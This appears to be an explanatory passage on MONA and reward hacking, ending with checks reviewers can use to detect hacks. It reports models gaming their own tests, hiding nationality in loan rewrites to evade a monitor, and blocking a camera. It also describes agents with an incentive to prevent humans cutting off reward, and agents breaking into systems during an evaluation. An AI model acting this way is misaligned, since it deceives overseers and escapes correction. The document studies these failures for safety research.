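r(s, a) + γ × E[ V(s′) ]

where the second term is the discounted return the agent expects after this step. MONA replaces that term with a judgement by an overseer:

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

Here rᴵ is the immediate reward, and rᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. The overseer must estimate this without seeing what the action leads to. Training then treats each step separately, as if γ were 0. The agent can still learn to act for the long run, but only in ways the overseer understands well enough to approve.

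Farquhar and colleagues prove that a perfect overseer's approval leads to the best policy, as in the earlier case of a myopic agent whose reward already included the future. Approval based on a worse policy can also help. When approval in the snack problem is based on the coin-toss values, the agent still works, continues and finishes. It collects the full 8.1, although the coin-toss policy averages only 3.2. In general, an agent that optimises perfectly does at least as well as the policy the approval is based on.

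MONA uses the same formula as Cheng and colleagues' heuristic method at λ = 0, but unlike that method, it never lengthens the horizon during training.

The short horizon is essential because each approval already includes the value of future rewards. Suppose an ordinary agent with γ = 0.9 receives the perfect overseer's approvals as rewards: 8.1 for working, 9 for continuing and 7.29 for going back. The agent would then get a discounted return of 24.3 from working, continuing and finishing, but about 77 from moving between S and B forever, so it never finishes.

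### What the incentive theorem covers

Farquhar and colleagues analyse the method with a causal influence diagram, in which arrows run from each cause to its effects. An agent has a control incentive over something if a path of arrows leads from the agent's decision, through that thing, to a reward the agent considers when deciding.

In the diagram for an ordinary agent, arrows lead from the current action to the state it produces, from that state to all later states, and from each state to a reward. All these rewards count, so the agent has an incentive to control every later state and reward. For a MONA agent, only the immediate reward and the approval count. The theorem is that it has an incentive to control these two and the state its action immediately produces, but nothing later. Training therefore gives it no reason to prepare a hack that increases its reward in a later step.

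The agent still has an incentive to influence the approval itself, for example by making a bad action sound sensible to a human rater. The theorem also doesn't guarantee good behaviour. An agent may take the first step of a hack because that step happens to earn approval, or it may hack because of aims it picked up in earlier training.

### Tests, loans and a blocked camera

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three environments built to allow multi-step hacks. Two of the environments used Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model from 2024, in episodes of two steps. In those two, both methods received the same rewards and differed only in their optimisation horizon.

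In the first environment, the model read a programming problem, wrote ten tests and then wrote code. Another copy of the model scored each test on whether it was valid and correct, but not on how well the tests covered the problem. The reward for the code depended on how many of the model's own tests it passed.

One problem was to determine whether a triangle is isosceles. If all ten tests use triangles with three different sides, the tests are valid and correct, but a program that always answers "False" passes them. The reward for tests had a tenth of the weight of the reward for code, so these tests and this program together score 0.1 + 1 = 1.1, leaving aside small adjustments for format and length. Ten varied tests, with code that passes eight of them, score 0.1 + 0.8 = 0.9. Ordinary training therefore favours the easy tests. Under MONA, both sets of tests earn 0.1, and the later reward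 for code has no effect on which tests the model learns to write.

Over ten runs of each method, ordinary training earned more reward but did worse on a hidden set of good tests. Models in both groups tried hacks during training, but only ordinary training reinforced them. To leave room for improvement, the researchers had told the model it was a "bad programmer" and should write incorrect solutions, and they believe this affected how it learned.

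In the second environment, the model reviewed made-up loan applications. It first had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject it using only the rewritten text. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that whether cash flow was positive or negative predicted the correct answer 70% of the time, while nationality predicted it every time.

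After ordinary training, the model scored higher than should have been possible without using nationality, while the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. The model had learned to hide the applicant's nationality in the tone of its rewrites. In one example, it favourably described the finances of a Welsh applicant with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113. When the researchers changed only her nationality to English, the model wrote that she had "very little disposable income". Changing nationalities across the data greatly reduced this model's score, which confirmed that its decisions depended on them. It had no such effect on the MONA model, which scored about as well as possible without using nationality.

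The monitor may not have taught the model to hide anything. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the penalty, so the model earned reward for mentioning nationality, and it still hid the information. They suspect the model tended to avoid mentioning nationality even before training.

The third environment was a small grid with two boxes and a hole. Pushing a box into the hole earned a reward of 1, and each step subtracted 0.01. A camera ended the episode when it detected a box going in. The intended solution was to push in one box, but an agent could use a box to block the camera's view and then push both boxes in. An agent that took 10 steps to complete the intended solution would earn a total of 0.90, while one that took 30 steps to block the camera and push in both boxes would earn 1.70.

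Here the approval came from the values of a policy that pushed in one box. The MONA agent learned to do the same, while agents with longer optimisation horizons blocked the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval, a very short horizon sometimes failed to solve the task. Even with large errors, they could find a horizon long enough to solve it and short enough to avoid the hack.

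Farquhar and colleagues also had two agents compete in a series of auctions, expecting ordinary training to teach them to take turns winning at very low prices. The agents tried various ways of coordinating, including using the size of an opening bid to signal how much they could pay, but they always went back to bidding up to their limits, as they did under MONA. Ordinary training doesn't always find a multi-step hack, even when the hack would earn more reward.

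### Why approval must not depend on outcomes

An obvious way to automate approval is to simulate what happens next. Farquhar and colleagues tried this with the loan applications. They had a copy of the model that no longer learned make a decision from each rewritten application, and they based approval on whether that decision was correct.

The agent learned the hack again, writing more positively about applicants of some nationalities, and the frozen model responded to the tone. Separating the agent from its own future decisions didn't help, because approval depended on whether the rewrite led to a correct decision, and the agent could still achieve that by passing hidden information about nationality to the frozen model.

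The table lists ways to set approval, roughly from safest to least safe according to Farquhar and colleagues.

| How the overseer judges an action | Main weakness |
|---|---|
| Predicts how they would finish the task themselves | Rules out plans the overseer couldn't carry out |
| Predicts how useful the action will be if the agent continues | Rules out good actions the overseer doesn't understand |
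| Asks a better predictor, such as a prediction market | The predictor may foresee a hack and report only that the reward will be high |
| Finishes the task in a simulator and checks the result | The agent may nudge the overseer into completing a hack |
| Has the agent finish the task in a simulator | Allows any hack that works in the simulator |
| Has the agent finish the task for real | Same incentives as ordinary training |

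They expect the second method to be the right choice in many cases, and used it for the tests and the loans.

### What MONA gives up

MONA doesn't prevent single-step hacks. In the programming environment, the model could still write code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The designer therefore has to choose steps small enough for the overseer to judge accurately. If one step covered writing both the tests and the code, the model could carry out the original hack within that step.

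MONA also discourages good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand. In a 2016 match against the Go champion Lee Sedol, the program AlphaGo played a move that looked like a blunder to top players but turned out to be brilliant. An overseer would probably have disapproved of it. Go has a perfectly specified reward, so a surprising move that wins is a good move, but when the reward may be wrong, a surprising strategy that earns a high reward could be either a good new strategy or one that exploits a flaw in the reward.

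A compromise is to count the actual rewards for the next M steps and use approval for everything after that. A larger M usually makes the agent more capable and gives it more opportunities to hack the reward, but there are exceptions. Farquhar and colleagues construct a problem in which a one-step agent earns 91 and a two-step agent loses 91.

In January 2025, the MONA paper did not recommend the method for the systems of the time. It described the possible harm as limited and advised developers to improve monitoring first. But it warned against using a monitor's verdict as a reward in ordinary long-horizon training, because the agent may learn to avoid detection instead of stopping the behaviour. It compared this to treating an infection with a weak antibiotic, which leaves the resistant bacteria alive.

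### The dispute over myopic training

Ngo argued in 2020 that myopic training has serious drawbacks and adds little safety. The supervisor of a myopic learner must be able to tell in advance which actions will lead to a good result, whereas an ordinary learner's supervisor only needs to recognise the result. In Go, the supervisor would have to understand each strong move before the program had learned to play it.

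He also pointed out that the two kinds of training can favour exactly the same behaviour. For any approval M(s, a), there is a reward

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ × max over a′ of M(s′, a′)

for which M gives the optimal action values of an ordinary agent. If approval in the snack problem equals the true value of each action, the formula gives 8.1 − 0.9 × 9 = 0 for working and 10 for finishing, which are the original rewards. To predict such approval accurately, a model may have to plan as far ahead as it would to maximise the return. Myopic training therefore needn't produce a model that thinks myopically. Carlsmith makes a related point in the report *Scheming AIs*: even short training episodes may encourage long-term goals if their purpose is to teach long-term optimisation.

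Defenders of myopic training accept that it may produce a model that plans ahead, but argue that mistakes in approval do less damage than mistakes in rewards. Suppose an error gives a reward of 100 on the fifth step of some route. With γ = 0.9, this adds 0.9⁴ × 100 = 65.6 to the value of the first step, which gives an ordinary agent a strong incentive to take that route. A myopic agent would follow it only if the approval favoured each step along the way. Defenders also expect people to be better at judging actions than at writing rewards. For example, a person watching the boat would be very unlikely to approve of it going round in circles.

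Ngo acknowledged that the equivalence also holds only if the agent can't influence its own evaluation. The agent could do so in all three of Farquhar and colleagues' environments. But Ngo argued that myopic training wouldn't prevent manipulation either, because a supervisor who trains an agent for difficult tasks has to predict what it will do later. If the agent writes a misleading report one paragraph at a time, a supervisor who imagines the whole report to judge the first paragraph may be misled by the imagined report.

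The loan experiment partly supports both sides. MONA prevented the hack when approval depended only on the rewritten text, but not when it depended on a simulated decision. However, approval of the text alone was enough partly because the task needed little foresight. It remains unclear whether an agent can learn a long and difficult task from approval that doesn't depend on outcomes.

### Rewards that come from the world

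In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) expect agents to gain superhuman abilities by learning mainly from their own experience. Raters who judge actions in advance limit such agents, because they can't reward a strategy whose merits they don't see. Silver and Sutton therefore want rewards to depend less on human judgement and more on measured results. For example, an agent that helps someone get fit might be rewarded based on the person's heart rate, sleep and daily steps.

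TechRepublic's *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?* reports that David Silver and Richard Sutton date the start of this era to AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system that reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2024. AlphaProof learned by working with a program that checks formal proofs. Formal proof is an unusually good case for grounded rewards because the checker accepts only valid proofs. Fitness is harder to measure. An agent rewarded for a person's daily step count could persuade the person to attach the step counter to a dog, which would raise the count without making the person fitter.

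Silver and Sutton suggest using feedback from people to adjust the reward when it leads to bad results. Byrnes replies in *The era of experience has an unsolved technical alignment problem* that nobody yet knows how to design a reward that would make a very capable agent of this kind care about people. He is concerned about future systems that rely on reinforcement learning much more than OpenAI's 2025 reasoning model o3 did. He considered o3's dishonesty a minor training problem that companies would soon correct, because they could easily detect and penalise flagrant lying.

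Feedback can correct only what people notice, and they may notice too late. In August 2026, OpenAI and METR published reports on agents that broke into another company's systems during a security evaluation, apparently in large part to find out how the evaluation was scored.

### Proposals to restrict long-term planners

Some researchers doubt that better rewards or approval will be enough. In *Regulating advanced artificial agents*, Cohen, Kolt and colleagues (2024) argue that developers should not be allowed to build sufficiently capable long-term planning agents. They also want strict controls on the resources needed to build these agents.

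People can withhold an agent's reward, so an agent that plans to maximise future reward has an incentive to stop them from interfering. Suppose the agent receives a reward of 1 at every step and its discount factor, γ, is 0.999, which makes its expected future reward worth 1,000. If there is a 10% chance that people will cut off the reward permanently, preventing this is worth 100 to the agent, or 100 times the reward from a single step. If γ is 0, the agent values only immediate reward, so preventing a future cutoff is worth nothing to it.

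CHAI's *Regulating Advanced Artificial Agents* (2024), a summary from the Berkeley centre where Cohen worked, explains why testing may not help. Testers may have to give an agent a real chance to escape human control to find out whether it would, because its good behaviour reveals little without one. The article's press release, *Governance frameworks should address the prospect of AI systems that cannot be safely tested* (2024), adds that the authors did not believe any system then in existence could threaten human survival.

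The argument applies most directly to agents that score their plans by predicted reward. As noted in the discussion of wireheading, researchers disagree about whether training produces such agents. A regulator would also have to decide which systems count as long-term planners, which is difficult because even a model-free network can learn to plan internally.

Many existing rules apply to systems above a certain scale of computation. In *AI agents should be regulated based on autonomous action sequences*, Osogami (2025) argues that this is insufficient because an agent can gain much of its ability from computation at the time of use. The paper proposes basing rules instead on the sequence of actions an agent takes autonomously, which would cover the agent however it was trained. But the length of a sequence is a poor guide to its danger, since an agent can sort thousands of files harmlessly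 or do serious damage with a few commands.

### Checks a reviewer can run

A reviewer can start by comparing the reward with a better measure that the agent never trains on, such as the hidden tests in the programming experiment. This measure can be slow and expensive because it only has to be applied to a sample of episodes. If the reward keeps rising while the measure falls, the agent is probably exploiting the reward. Pan and colleagues' results are a reason to repeat the comparison for each larger model. If developers use the measure to choose between many versions of an agent, they are indirectly optimising for it and will need a new one.

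The next check is to train the agent with several optimisation horizons while keeping the step-by-step rewards the same. If a longer horizon raises the reward the agent collects but lowers the hidden score, the cause is more likely to be a multi-step hack than estimation error. Estimation error can lower the hidden score at longer horizons, as in Jiang and colleagues' experiments, but it tends to lower the collected reward too.

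Rare hacks can go unnoticed in average scores, so someone should read the episodes with the highest reward. If 2% of episodes contain a hack, a random sample of 50 has a 36% chance of including none of them. A hack that yields a high reward should be more common among the top episodes. Reviewers should read each episode from the beginning, since the step that made the hack possible may have come long before the reward.

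It also helps to work out the highest score an agent could achieve by doing the task as intended. In the loan data, cash flow alone gives the correct answer 70% of the time, so a model that is right 95% of the time must be using something else. To find out what, a reviewer can change one input at a time, as Farquhar and colleagues did with nationality, and see whether the decisions change.

Finally, developers should keep at least one monitor out of training. If the monitor they train against flags fewer problems while the separate one flags as many as before, the agent has probably learned to avoid detection by the first monitor.
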